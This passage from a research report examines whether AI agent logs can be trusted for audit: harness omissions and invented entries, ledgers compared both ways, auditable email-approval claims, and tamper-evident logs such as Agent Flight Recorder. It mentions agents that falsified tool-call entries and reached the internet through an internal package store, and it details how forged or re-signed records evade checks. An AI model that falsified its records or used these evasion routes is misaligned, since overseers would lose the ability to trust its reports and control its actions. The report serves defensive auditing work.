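The 115 altered copies simulate someone editing a record after the run. In another test, Dai and colleagues modified the harness, aider, to write false records during 28 runs. In 14 runs, it left out the model's first reply. In the other 14, it added a paragraph that the model had not produced, claiming that the agent had re-run the failing test and the whole test suite and that everything passed.

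The researchers' software computed a hash chain over aider's record, and the chain verified in all 28 runs. Nobody had edited the records, but 14 lacked a reply and 14 contained a false entry, which fits Zhao's proof about integrity and completeness.

Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the invented paragraph in all 14 of its answers about those runs, but attributed it to the agent. When the researchers asked directly whether each record was faithful, the model identified the invented paragraph every time. The record contained no output from the supposed test run, which was a reason to doubt the paragraph. The direct question helped much less with omissions. The model called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but it also said this of 5 of 13 faithful records.

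### Calls that SWE-agent did not save

In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, an unmodified SWE-agent left 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) out of its saved record. At least one call is missing from 19 of those runs. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time, and it rejected 21 of the missing calls because they arrived in batches. It rejected another 14 because they included a timeout setting that it does not accept. The researchers could not explain the remaining two. After these rejections, SWE-agent sent the model an error message explaining the problem, but saved neither the rejected call nor the message.

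This looks like a design flaw, and the refused calls did not change the code. But a record with this flaw would look the same if the refused call had been dangerous. If the retailer's harness worked this way, its record would lack the blocked $900 request that reveals a split refund. SWE-agent also dropped calls in 12 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the flaw is not specific to GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues examined 395 unaltered records and found 33 with a gap or mislabelled entry that could mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent.

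Records can also gain entries by accident. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines 2,334 public records of agents on the airline tasks of a customer-service benchmark. In 68% of them, the list of the agent's actions includes the grader's actions, because the grader replayed the correct solution through the same software to compute the score. In 58 records, the list shows the complete correct sequence even though the agent made no tool calls. The records themselves contain no sign of the error, but comparing them with the agent's own calls in the raw logs exposed it.

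### The ledger and the comparison in both directions

The remedy that Dai and colleagues test is a second record, which they call a ledger. It works in six steps.

1. The harness runs in a sandbox and reaches the model through a proxy, a program that passes messages on and keeps a copy. The proxy records the model's text, the tool calls it requests and the tool results that the harness sends back.
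2. Another recorder notes which processes start in the sandbox and which files change.
3. As the harness writes its own record, a separate program copies each addition into the ledger. If someone edits the original later, it will no longer match the copy.
4. A database stores all these entries. The recorders can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Hash chains link the entries, and a public timestamping service dates the latest fingerprint.
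5. After the run, a program compares the ledger with the record. Every model message, tool call and tool result that the proxy saw should appear in the record. If one is missing, the harness may have left it out.
6. The program then compares the record with the ledger. Every such item in the record should match one ledger entry word for word. If one has no match, the harness may have invented or reworded it.

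Suppose the retailer's harness logs $90 when the model requested a refund of $900. The ledger-to-record comparison finds no $900 request in the record, and the record-to-ledger comparison finds a $90 request that the model never made. Both comparisons are necessary because the first detects only missing entries and the second only invented ones. In the 28 false aider runs, the first comparison found all 14 missing replies and the second found all 14 invented paragraphs.

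The record-to-ledger comparison needs exceptions because harnesses legitimately write some things that they never send to the model. A common example is the result of the last tool call, when the run ends before the harness can send it. The researchers ended up with seven exceptions. Each depends on the record's structure, not its wording, since a dishonest harness could copy harmless wording into a false entry.

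The ledger adds little overhead. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The necessary data took up 1.08 times as much space as the harness's record, although the researchers' less efficient version used 2.78 times as much.

### How well the comparison worked

| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records flagged by the record-to-ledger comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New records from all five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all seven exceptions, 37 with the three named in advance |
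| GPT-5.5 runs on aider, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Later GPT-5.5 runs on cline and opencode | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The researchers wrote the basic matching rules without using any of the 115 new records, but they added some of the exceptions after seeing those records, so the low false-alarm figure in that test is weak evidence. The GPT-5.5 runs are a better test, because the researchers fixed every rule and exception before those runs produced any records. The comparisons flagged all 19 invented entries, 16 of 17 rewordings and 29 of 30 deletions. They raised no false alarms in 84 records, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, at 95% confidence.

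The ledger-to-record comparison did report omissions in 15 of those 84 unaltered records. These were not false alarms, since all 15 came from SWE-agent and lacked a tool call. The comparison missed the other four SWE-agent records with a missing call because of thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

A comparison that never raises an alarm might be insensitive. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a run on a different task, and every one produced findings. For opencode, the scoring script that the researchers had finalized beforehand found only 3 of 8 deletions because it could not read the exported database properly. It found all 8 after they decoded the export.

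A smaller test on financial agents had a similar result. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) describes 48 runs in which researchers removed the first tool call, or all of them, from a copy of the record. They compared each copy with a second record that the software made as each tool finished. The comparison flagged every incomplete copy and no complete one. A simpler check for the names of required tools caught only half of the incomplete copies. But both records came from the same process, so a fault or deliberate tampering there could have falsified both.

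### What the comparison missed

In the main GPT-5.5 test, Dai and colleagues missed only one reworded entry, which changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool result of a run. The harness had never sent that result to the model, so one of the exceptions covered it. This gap is awkward because the last test result is often what an auditor most wants to know.

Genuine text in the wrong place is also hard to catch. The researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and had it plant one false entry in each of 100 records, in two rounds of 50. The rules caught all 65 entries that contained new text. The other 35 repeated something the agent's model had said, and all of them passed the original rules because each matched a genuine ledger entry. For example, an honest "all tests pass" could reappear after a later change that broke the tests. The researchers tightened the rule on repeated text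 after the first round, and in the second round the new rule stopped all 19 attempts to reuse genuine text, even though the attacking model knew the rule. It also raised a few false alarms, including on 2 of 21 unaltered cline records.

Neither comparison covers messages from the user, so a harness could invent an instruction or approval and attribute it to the user without triggering a finding. A ledger of model traffic would also miss the duplicate refund described earlier, because the harness repeats that payment without calling the model.

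### A harness that lies to the model

A harness can also give the model false information. The researchers modified mini-SWE-agent so that, when the task's test failed, the harness replaced the output with a passing result before the model saw it. The harness wrote the same false result in its own record. The proxy's copy and the record therefore agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the result was false.

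The researchers detected false test results by checking the harness's record against exit codes, the numbers that programs return to the operating system when they end. Zero normally means success, so if the harness records a pass but the test program returned a nonzero code, the recorded result is false. The codes came from a system-call log kept outside the harness, a simpler form of the kernel-level recording that the AgentSight system performs. The harness recorded a false result in 11 of 14 runs. The exit codes exposed all 11 and produced no false findings in 14 honest runs.

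The lie did less damage than the researchers expected, since the agent still fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly answered that the agent had not fixed the fault when given only the record, but wrongly answered that it had when also given the ledger.

Two runs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the ledger did not help models name faults in the main experiment either. It changed each model's success rate by about two points or less, although the share of their quotations that counted as independent evidence rose by 5 to 12 points. The ledger was far more useful to a program that compared it with the record than to a model that read both.

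### When one operator runs both

The ledger is an independent record only if the harness cannot write to it. In the first runs, the harness had access to the database credentials and could have added entries in the outside recorder's name, though none of the five harnesses did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave each recorder its own account and blocked every network connection from the harness except the one through the proxy, and no connection bypassed the proxy.

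These measures do not protect the ledger from the operator. The operator owns the database, so it can remove the restriction on edits and rewrite the ledger and the record so that they agree. Like the checkpoint the retailer sent to its accountant, the public timestamp exposes later rewriting. But an operator that falsifies both the ledger and the record before requesting the timestamp will still get a valid one.

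The model's provider can supply an outside record. For the main GPT-5.5 test, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the proxy's log exactly. For cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, and those copies also matched. These results show that an honest ledger agrees with the provider's copies. The researchers did not test an operator that falsified its ledger.

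To catch such an operator, an auditor would have to obtain the copies directly from the provider. The copies would cover only what passed between the harness and the model, so for the retailer they could show that the model requested a $900 refund, but not whether the customer received it. They would also help little if the operator is the model's provider, as OpenAI was in July, because both records would be in the same trust domain.

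## What records can prove: a worked claim about an agent's emails

The Hearsay experiment tested whether a log matched the run it described. Auditors more often start with an operator's statement and must decide whether the records support it. Zhao and colleagues work through one such statement, "a person approves every external email," from a firm whose agent summarises documents about a legal matter and emails them to outsiders. They constructed the case and its records for teaching and did not run an agent.

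Nobody could check the statement as written, because it gives no time period, does not define "approval" and names no records. Such gaps are common. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in public documents from 12 AI model developers and found that only 21% were directly verifiable from the information released with them.

### Rewriting the claim

Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict, and if the auditor can obtain the records it names. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of them. The firm's statement becomes a claim about one month:

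| Element | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment that goes outside the firm must fall within a grant naming its recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. |
| Actions and period | All of the agent's emails to outside recipients in March 2026 that carried an attachment |
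| Records, with their writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's grant log and the mail gateway's delivery log |
| Decision rule | Supported, contradicted or undecidable, as defined below |

The authorization server issues grants, which are permissions. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, a server that computes its own hash of each attachment so an auditor can check whether the file sent was the one named in the grant.

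The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It covers only emails with attachments, so an agent could paste a confidential document into the body of a message without violating it. It also allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once. A customer who hears that an auditor "supported" the firm's claim should therefore ask which version the auditor tested.

The decision rule has three verdicts:

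- **Contradicted:** the records establish that the agent took an action within the claim's scope that violated the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, the grant log must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every one of those actions complied.
- **Undecidable:** neither of the above. The auditor names the record that is missing.

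Nian and colleagues used "undecidable" for a single action whose record lacks a necessary field, and Zhao and colleagues extend the term to claims about many actions. The requirement to settle the terms first comes from ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard under which practitioners check whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting an engagement. Settling the terms first also stops either side from choosing a convenient rule after seeing the records.

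### Five states of the evidence

| State | What the auditor has | Deciding record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration | None, since a configuration does not record emails | March claim undecidable |
| B | Matching entries in all three logs for email tx-19 | Grant log, matched with the delivery log | tx-19 complies |
| C | A confirmation in the agent's interface and a delivery for tx-23, but no grant | Complete grant log | March claim contradicted |
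| D | No grant reference for tx-31, and a gap in the grant log | The lost part of the grant log | tx-31 undecidable |
| E | Four deliveries, but three entries in a signed agent log | Delivery log, which does not identify the sender | Fourth email undecidable |

In state A, the configuration includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. This shows what the agent could do, but not what it did in March.

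In state B, the two records match. On 4 March at 10:02:11, the authorization server recorded that a user called alvarez had approved a grant for a particular recipient and file. At 10:02:15, the gateway logged the delivery of that file to that recipient. The email complied with P-7, but supporting the March claim requires the same match for every other email in scope. None of the five states supports the whole claim.

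In state C, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address on 6 March. Its log contains a confirmation from the chat interface under alvarez's account, but no grant. The gateway confirms the delivery, and the agent's entry shows the agent sent it. If the grant log is complete, this one email contradicts the March claim.

State D looks similar, but the firm lost the grant log for that hour when it moved its storage. A person may have approved a grant that the surviving records don't show, so reporting a violation would be an error. Zhao and colleagues treat the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. Without that finding, an operator that expects a contradiction would be better off losing the log. The researchers leave open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation.

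States C and D also affect each other. If the lost hour came before the agent sent tx-23, the missing log might have contained a grant for that email too, and the contradiction would no longer hold.

In state E, the agent's hash chain and signatures verify, but the gateway recorded an extra email from the agent's account. The agent may have bypassed its own log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person who shares the account may have sent the email. No grant matches the email, but the March claim covers only emails the agent sent. If the gateway had also recorded which program sent each message, the auditor might have been able to tell whether the agent sent this one.

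### Testing a log in both directions

Auditors of company accounts face the same problem when a ledger omits a sale or includes a fictitious one. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, explains that the two errors have to be tested for in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an auditor starts with a ledger entry and traces it back to the invoice and the customer's order. To test completeness, the auditor starts with the orders and checks that each one was recorded in the ledger.

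For the email agent, the occurrence test traces entries in the agent log to the delivery log, and the completeness test traces entries in the delivery log back to the agent log. In state E, an auditor who traced only the three logged emails could find all three at the gateway and miss the unlogged fourth. Dai and colleagues compared their ledger with the harness's record in both directions for the same reason.

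A company's customers, suppliers and banks keep their own records, so an auditor can start from those instead of the company's ledger. An agent's action may leave no such record unless the operator routes the action through a component that keeps a separate one.

### Why identical records must get the same verdict

Zhao and colleagues prove what the agent's log can and cannot establish under four assumptions:

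1. The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may omit actions, but it never records an action it did not take.
2. Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorization server, accurately record what passes through them. The audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
3. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
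4. A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

A decision rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

Here are two possible histories of March. In the first, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants, and logs both. In the second, it also sends email *c* without a grant and doesn't log it. The agent's log is the same in both histories, but the claim is true only in the first.

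An auditor who has only that log can't tell the two histories apart, so they must give both the same verdict. The only sound verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

Signatures and checkpoints cannot show that *c* was never logged. Suppose the agent signs each entry, links the entries in a hash chain and sends a checkpoint to an outside accountant every evening. Software computes the signatures, hashes and checkpoints from the logged entries. Because those entries are *a* and *b* in both histories, all three can be identical, and they verify in both.

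For the same reason, no sound rule can return "supported" when a violating action could have taken place without changing any independent record, however well the audited party protects its own entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, has the same limit. The log can reveal a missing batch of entries, but not an event missing from within a batch.

The delivery log can distinguish the two histories because it contains *c* only in the second. It shows that the email went out. If it also identifies the agent as the sender, and a complete grant log contains no matching grant, the two logs together prove the violation.

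### One violation is enough to refute the claim

Suppose the gateway delivered 200 of the agent's emails with attachments in March, and the auditor matches 199 of them to valid grants. If the grant log is complete and has no valid grant for the last email, that one email is enough to contradict the claim. If part of the log was lost and the grant might have been in it, the claim is undecidable.

Even 200 matches support the claim only if the gateway captured every email in scope. An auditor can catch a violation with incomplete records if the records about that email are good enough, but needs evidence about every email to support the claim, including any the agent did not log.

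The standard is strict because the claim covers every email. Financial auditors often test samples and disregard errors too small to matter, but Zhao and colleagues exclude both practices. If an auditor drew 50 of the 200 emails at random from the delivery log and found no violations, that would be good evidence that violations were rare, but not that there were none. A sample from the agent's log would be less useful, since an unlogged email could not appear in it.

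### A click and a grant

The agent's interface wrote the record that alvarez clicked "confirm" before the agent sent tx-23, so the firm cannot use that record to support a claim that a person approved the email. If nobody had clicked and the interface had logged a confirmation anyway, the authorization server and the gateway would hold the same records.

Even a genuine click may not cover what the agent did next. A hijacked agent could ask alvarez to approve sending a summary to the outside lawyer, then send a different file to a journalist. A grant that names the lawyer's address and the summary's hash would not cover that email. An auditor could spot the mismatch in the delivery log afterwards, and a gateway that checked grants before delivery could block the email.

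Kasselman and colleagues likewise write that a confirmation in an agent's interface is not authorization on its own and must be tied to a grant from the authorization server. For example, the server can notify the user's phone, and the user approves or refuses in an authenticator app without giving the agent any credentials. They note that mid-task approval may need further design work, because the protocol they suggest was not built for it.

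Their draft also lists the minimum contents of an audit log, including the agent, the tool and the requested action. Zhao and colleagues point out that the list does not require the details that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A firm's log could therefore meet the minimum and still not be enough to determine compliance with P-7.

The grant must also have been valid when the agent used it. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a record cannot establish whether authority was valid unless it covers the authority's scope, timing and any revocation. If alvarez had approved the grant for tx-19 at 10:02:11 and withdrawn it two seconds later, the email would wrongly appear to comply in a log that recorded only approvals.

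Neither a click nor a grant shows what alvarez understood. People cannot tell what is in a file from its hash, so they rely on the description on the approval screen, which may be wrong. Zhao and colleagues warn that asking people to approve every action may encourage them to accept whatever the system proposes, and suggest having them approve limited batches instead. That is plausible, but the paper gives no evidence that people review batches more carefully.

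### When independent writers err or collude

The case is weakest where it relies on the independence of the gateway and the authorization server, because the firm's own IT team exports the delivery log and its identity team exports the grant log. These records help if the agent misbehaves, its harness omits an email, or an intruder controls only the agent's host. They do not protect against a firm that edits its own records, because the firm controls all three logs.

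The proof about identical records shows that if the audited party is the whole firm, no sound rule can support the March claim from the three logs, because none of them is independent. If the logs contradicted the claim, that would still be credible, since the firm has little reason to hide a grant that would clear it.

Financial auditing has rules for this problem. Under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard set by the US audit regulator (the PCAOB), evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable independent source rather than from inside the company, or if the auditor obtains it directly. If the company passes on electronic information from an outsider, the auditor must test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should prevent changes. By this standard, an auditor of the email agent would do better to collect delivery records directly from an outside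 mail provider than to accept the IT team's export.

An outside party's name on a document is not enough proof either. Fortune (2020), citing the Financial Times, reported that EY auditors relied on documents from the payments company Wirecard and an outside trustee to verify funds at a Singapore bank. The bank later said neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there. The Irish Times (2023) reported that former Wirecard manager Oliver Bellenhaus told a Munich court about creating fake bank statements and balance confirmations in a trustee's name.

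Independent writers can also fail together without being dishonest. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) models an AI auditor that shares components with the agent it audits. If each misses a fault with probability *p* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). The same arithmetic applies to two logs. If each loses 10% of emails, 1% of emails are missing from both when their failures are independent, 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5, and 10% when they always fail together. Two logs on the same storage system could therefore add much less protection than two that fail independently.

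An accurate record can also cover less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a survey of 3,413 public web addresses that excluded 82 because the software might have read only part of the page. In 74 of these cases, the software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of such a page is correct, but only for the part that the software read. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that each record include a statement of whether the observation finished, what it covers and what it excludes. If the gateway log had such a statement, the auditor would learn about an outage in March, for example.

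The proof that the agent's log cannot support the claim still holds if independent writers can err or lie, because even more histories then fit the same records, making the claim harder to support. But these problems could undermine findings that rely on accurate records, such as the match in state B and the contradiction in state C. For example, if the authorization server lost a valid grant for tx-23 without anyone noticing, the auditor would wrongly report a violation.

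The assumption that the audited party records only actions it took is also unsafe. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified tool-call entries in July. In state C, the gateway's record proves that the email left the firm, but only the agent's log shows that the agent sent it.

The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. A complete delivery log covers only emails that pass through the gateway, so it would have no entry for any attachments the agent sent through a webmail site. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal package store in the July incident.

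### The proposed test

Zhao and colleagues did not test the method, but they propose a test. Researchers would start with complete records that contain known violations. They would then delete fields, whole records or the independent log, and re-sign a shortened agent log so that it still verifies. Auditors would apply the method to the damaged records, and the researchers would count correct verdicts, correct uses of "undecidable" and false contradictions, and time each check.

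The list does not separately count false findings of support, which may be the most harmful errors because they clear an operator that broke its policy. The test also does not cover an independent writer that errs or colludes.

Janssen plans a related experiment with three panels of experts. The first panel would receive only a log of actions, times and permissions. The second would also see how the events were connected, and the third would see all of this plus the legal category of each event. If the first panel answered questions about the connections as well as the third did, Janssen's criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. Janssen's July report gives no results.

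## A hash-linked log anchored outside the host: Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder*, which Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner published in September 2026, uses cryptography to expose later changes to the entries in an agent's log. It links the agent's actions in a hash chain and regularly publishes a fingerprint of the log on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The method cannot reveal actions that were never logged, and the paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

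### From a tool call to a published fingerprint

If the retailer's support agent used the recorder, the $900 refund would go through six steps.

1. The recorder intercepts the tool call and fills in eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent drew on, the software versions, and any agent that delegated the task.
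2. It converts these fields into a standard sequence of bytes, so that the same content always has the same fingerprint.
3. It stores the full content separately and adds a short entry to the log. The entry holds a sequence number, the content's hash and the previous entry's hash.
4. After a fixed number of entries (100 in most of the tests), it closes the batch, which the researchers call an epoch. A Merkle tree reduces the epoch's entries to a single hash, the Merkle root.
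5. It hashes this root together with the previous epoch's result: epoch root(t) = SHA-256( Merkle root(t), epoch root(t − 1) ).
6. It sends the epoch root to a small program on the blockchain, which stores it with the sender's account, the epoch number and the time.

If someone later removes a whole epoch, the next epoch root no longer matches the one before it.

The operator's own software fills in the approval field, so the field has the authorship problem described earlier. The researchers therefore recommend that it contain the approver's signature on that specific action. They leave the model's reasoning out of the log, partly because model providers may prohibit recording it.

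Only hashes go on the blockchain, so the retailer can prove that an entry exists without showing what it contains. If the retailer encrypts the content, each entry has its own key, and an auditor investigating three refunds out of a thousand needs only three keys. But the software derives those keys from one key per epoch, so a court that obtained the epoch key could read everything in that epoch. Destroying a single entry's key also doesn't permanently erase its content, because the epoch key can be used to derive it again. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, deletes old encrypted content but keeps the hashes, so its chain can still be verified.

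Agent Flight Recorder acknowledges that its cryptography is standard. Linking records by their hashes goes back to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who used it in 1991 to make digital documents hard to backdate. To insert a backdated document, a forger would have to change every later link, including those other people had already received.

### Proving that one refund is in the log

The toy formula from the three-entry chain also works for a tree. Each refund's fingerprint is the remainder of 31 × 7 plus the amount, after division by 997. Each pair of neighbours then combines into the remainder of 31 × left + right. With five more refunds after the original three, the tree looks like this:

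| Level | Values, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Refunds 1 to 8 | $40, $900, $25, $60, $310, $15, $120, $75 |
| Fingerprints of single refunds | 257, 120, 242, 277, 527, 232, 337, 292 |
| Fingerprints of pairs | 111, 800, 617, 769 |
| Fingerprints of fours | 253, 953 |
| Root | 820 |

Suppose an auditor has only the root, 820, and wants to check that the $900 refund is in the log. The retailer supplies the refund's position and three fingerprints: 257 for its neighbour, 800 for the next pair and 953 for the other half of the tree. The auditor computes the refund's own fingerprint, 120, and works upwards:

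- 31 × 257 + 120 = 8,087, which leaves 111.
- 31 × 111 + 800 = 4,241, which leaves 253.
- 31 × 253 + 953 = 8,796, which leaves 820.

The result matches the root, so the refund is in the log. This calculation is called an inclusion proof. If the retailer claimed the refund was $90, the same three fingerprints would give 70, which doesn't match the root. Each extra fingerprint doubles the number of entries the proof can cover, so an epoch of 100 entries needs seven fingerprints and a log of a million needs 20.

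A plain hash chain has no such shortcut. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that, for a log of 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event was present could take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, compared with 3 kilobytes with the paper's tree.

### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows that one entry was in the log at one moment, but the outside accountant who received a checkpoint on 4 March needs to know whether today's log still contains everything that was in it then.

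At that time the tree had three refunds. Its root combined the first pair, 111, with the third refund, 242, to give 692. The accountant now has two checkpoints, "3 entries, 692" and "8 entries, 820", and asks the retailer for a consistency proof. The retailer sends four fingerprints: 111, 242, 277 and 953. The accountant uses them twice:

- 111 and 242 give 692, the old root.
- 242 and 277 give 800, then 111 and 800 give 253, and finally 253 and 953 give 820, the new root.

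Since the same 111 and 242 lead to both roots, the accountant can tell that the first three refunds have not changed without seeing any of the amounts. If the retailer had changed $900 to $90, the first pair's fingerprint would be 298, and the old root would come out as 507. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find other fingerprints that fit both roots and hide a change.

The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system that publicly logs the certificates browsers use to verify websites. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates issued without permission. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines both proofs and adds a safeguard that the toy lacks. Before hashing, the log's software puts one fixed byte in front of an entry and a different one in front of a pair, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

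*Agent Flight Recorder* builds a separate tree for each epoch instead of one growing tree. To confirm that epoch 50 continues from epoch 40, a reader follows the ten links between their roots.

### What the tampering tests found

The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated actions in four ways, at ten positions each. They edited an entry, deleted one, swapped two adjacent entries, or created a fork, which is a second version of the log that matches the first up to some point and then differs. An operator could use a fork to show one history to an auditor and another to a customer.

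| Tampering | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deletion | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reordering | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fork | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain did not detect changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle tree detected them because the software had already closed the final epoch (10,000 entries fill exactly 100 epochs). In a log that stopped partway through an epoch, the newest entries would not yet have that protection.

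The first three rows make the chain and the trees look stronger than they are. Those tests changed entries but left the stored hashes alone, and a competent forger would recompute them. The fork test is closer to a real forgery because the researchers ran the second version through its own recorder, so every hash in it was correct. The chain and the trees caught none of the ten forks, while comparing the forked epochs with the published roots caught all of them.

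The recorder is fast enough for practical use. The median time to log an action was 48 microseconds, against 20 for plain logging, and an entry used 512 bytes instead of 272. The increases are about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, but the paper's summary presents the totals as the increases. Preparing the blockchain transaction at the end of each epoch took around 30 milliseconds, though a production system could do this in the background. On 38 actions from real coding runs, the full system added about 14 microseconds.

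The structured fields also made the log easier to search, a benefit that does not depend on the hashes or the blockchain. In one simulated attack, searching the text of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while searching by field returned only the relevant entry.

### Five hundred failed forgeries, and the missing key

A perfect detection rate depends heavily on what the attacker has access to. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) tested a log of human decisions about whether a halted agent may resume. The log's entries are chained with keyed hashes, so computing an entry's fingerprint requires a secret key. Fernandez tampered with ten-entry logs in five ways, 100 times each: changing a field, deleting an entry, swapping two entries, inserting a random fingerprint, and forging the first fingerprint and copying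 it into the next entry. The check caught all 500 attempts.

The attacker did not have the key in any of these trials. An attacker with the key could delete a decision and recompute every later fingerprint, and the check would never detect the deletion because it performs the same calculation with the same key. The attacker could remove a refusal this way but could not turn it into an approval, because each decision also carries the signature of the person who made it.

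The trials also didn't test removing entries from the end of the log, which doesn't require the key. The verifier in *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, can detect this by checking a log against an entry count and latest hash stored elsewhere. In the current release, the operator has to arrange that storage.

An intruder who controls the host can usually take the key, and the operator has it from the start. Signed logs have the same weakness. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), whose *NovaFabric* system seals records of whole agent runs, acknowledges that a key holder can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

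### Keys that erase themselves

One defence against a stolen key is to destroy each key after use. An intruder who takes over a machine today then cannot secretly change what the machine logged yesterday. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described this property, called forward integrity, in a 1997 report. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* presented a practical scheme the following year.

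In such a scheme, the logging machine starts with a key, K1, and a trusted machine elsewhere keeps a copy. The logging machine computes a keyed fingerprint of the first entry with K1, hashes K1 to get K2, and erases K1. It uses K2 for the second entry, and so on. To check the log, the trusted machine starts from its copy of K1 and recomputes all the keys.

An intruder who breaks in after entry 100 finds only K101 on the machine. From it, the intruder can compute K102 and every later key, but not the earlier ones, because reversing the hash is infeasible. Changing entry 50 would require K50, which is no longer on the machine.

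Entry 101 has no such protection, because the intruder holds its key and can write a false entry that will verify. Kelsey himself warns, in an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that the method works only if the machine can be trusted when it writes the logs. The intruder can also delete the last few entries and stop logging, which would look like a crash unless someone outside the machine knew how many entries there had been.

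Erasing keys does not protect against the operator either, since an operator that keeps a copy of K1 can rebuild the entire log. Crosby and Wallach therefore do not assume that the logger was ever honest. In their model, whoever submits an event immediately passes the log's new checkpoint to outside auditors, who then demand inclusion and consistency proofs. The method needs at least one honest auditor. Audits must also be frequent, because a logger that knows nobody will check an entry can alter it without being caught.

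### How much stays exposed between anchors

Publishing a root protects only the entries it covers. An intruder who takes control of the host just before the next anchor can rewrite every entry logged since the previous one, and the new root will match the rewritten log.

The July 2026 incident gives a realistic rate of activity, with about 17,600 recorded actions in roughly 108 hours, or 163 an hour and 2.7 a minute. If one recorder had logged them all and anchored every hour, up to about 160 actions would have been exposed at any moment. Anchoring every minute would have reduced this to about three. More actions would have been exposed during busy periods. On 11 July, the agents took 7,677 actions, an average of about 320 an hour, so hourly anchoring would have left up to about that many exposed.

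More frequent anchoring costs more. *Agent Flight Recorder*'s designers measured the computing charge for 100 anchors on a test network and converted it into dollars at assumed prices. One anchor would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and about 0.23 cents on a "layer 2" network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in batches. At those prices, anchoring for the full 108 hours would have cost:

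| Anchor every | Actions exposed, average rate | Actions exposed, 11 July | Anchors | Ethereum | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 163 | 320 | 108 | $744 | $0.25 |
| 10 minutes | 27 | 53 | 648 | $4,461 | $1.49 |
| Minute | 2.7 | 5.3 | 6,480 | $44,615 | $14.87 |

Anchoring every minute is therefore affordable only on the cheaper network. Agent Flight Recorder anchors after a set number of entries, not a set time. It assumes one action per second, so an epoch of 100 entries would close in 100 seconds. At July's average rate, the epoch would take 37 minutes to close, and on 10 July, a quiet day, it would take more than two hours. Closing the epoch after 100 entries or one minute, whichever came first, would limit both the number of exposed entries and how long they stay exposed.

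*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a response to the July incident, also proposes anchoring agents' records on a blockchain, and suggests varying the interval between anchors by risk. Routine messages would wait for the next batch, while approvals, data transfers and changes of privileges might be anchored immediately. Brömme has not tested the design, but the idea is sensible for the retailer, which could anchor each refund above $500 at once and leave the rest for the hourly batch.

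The anchoring interval limits only what an intruder can do to entries made before the break-in. The intruder can falsify anything the host records afterwards for as long as they stay, and frequent anchors would only preserve the false entries. The same problem arises with a dishonest harness, as in the Hearsay runs where aider's false records had valid hash chains. Brömme also distinguishes an unchanged record from an authentic one, because a compromised system could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute.

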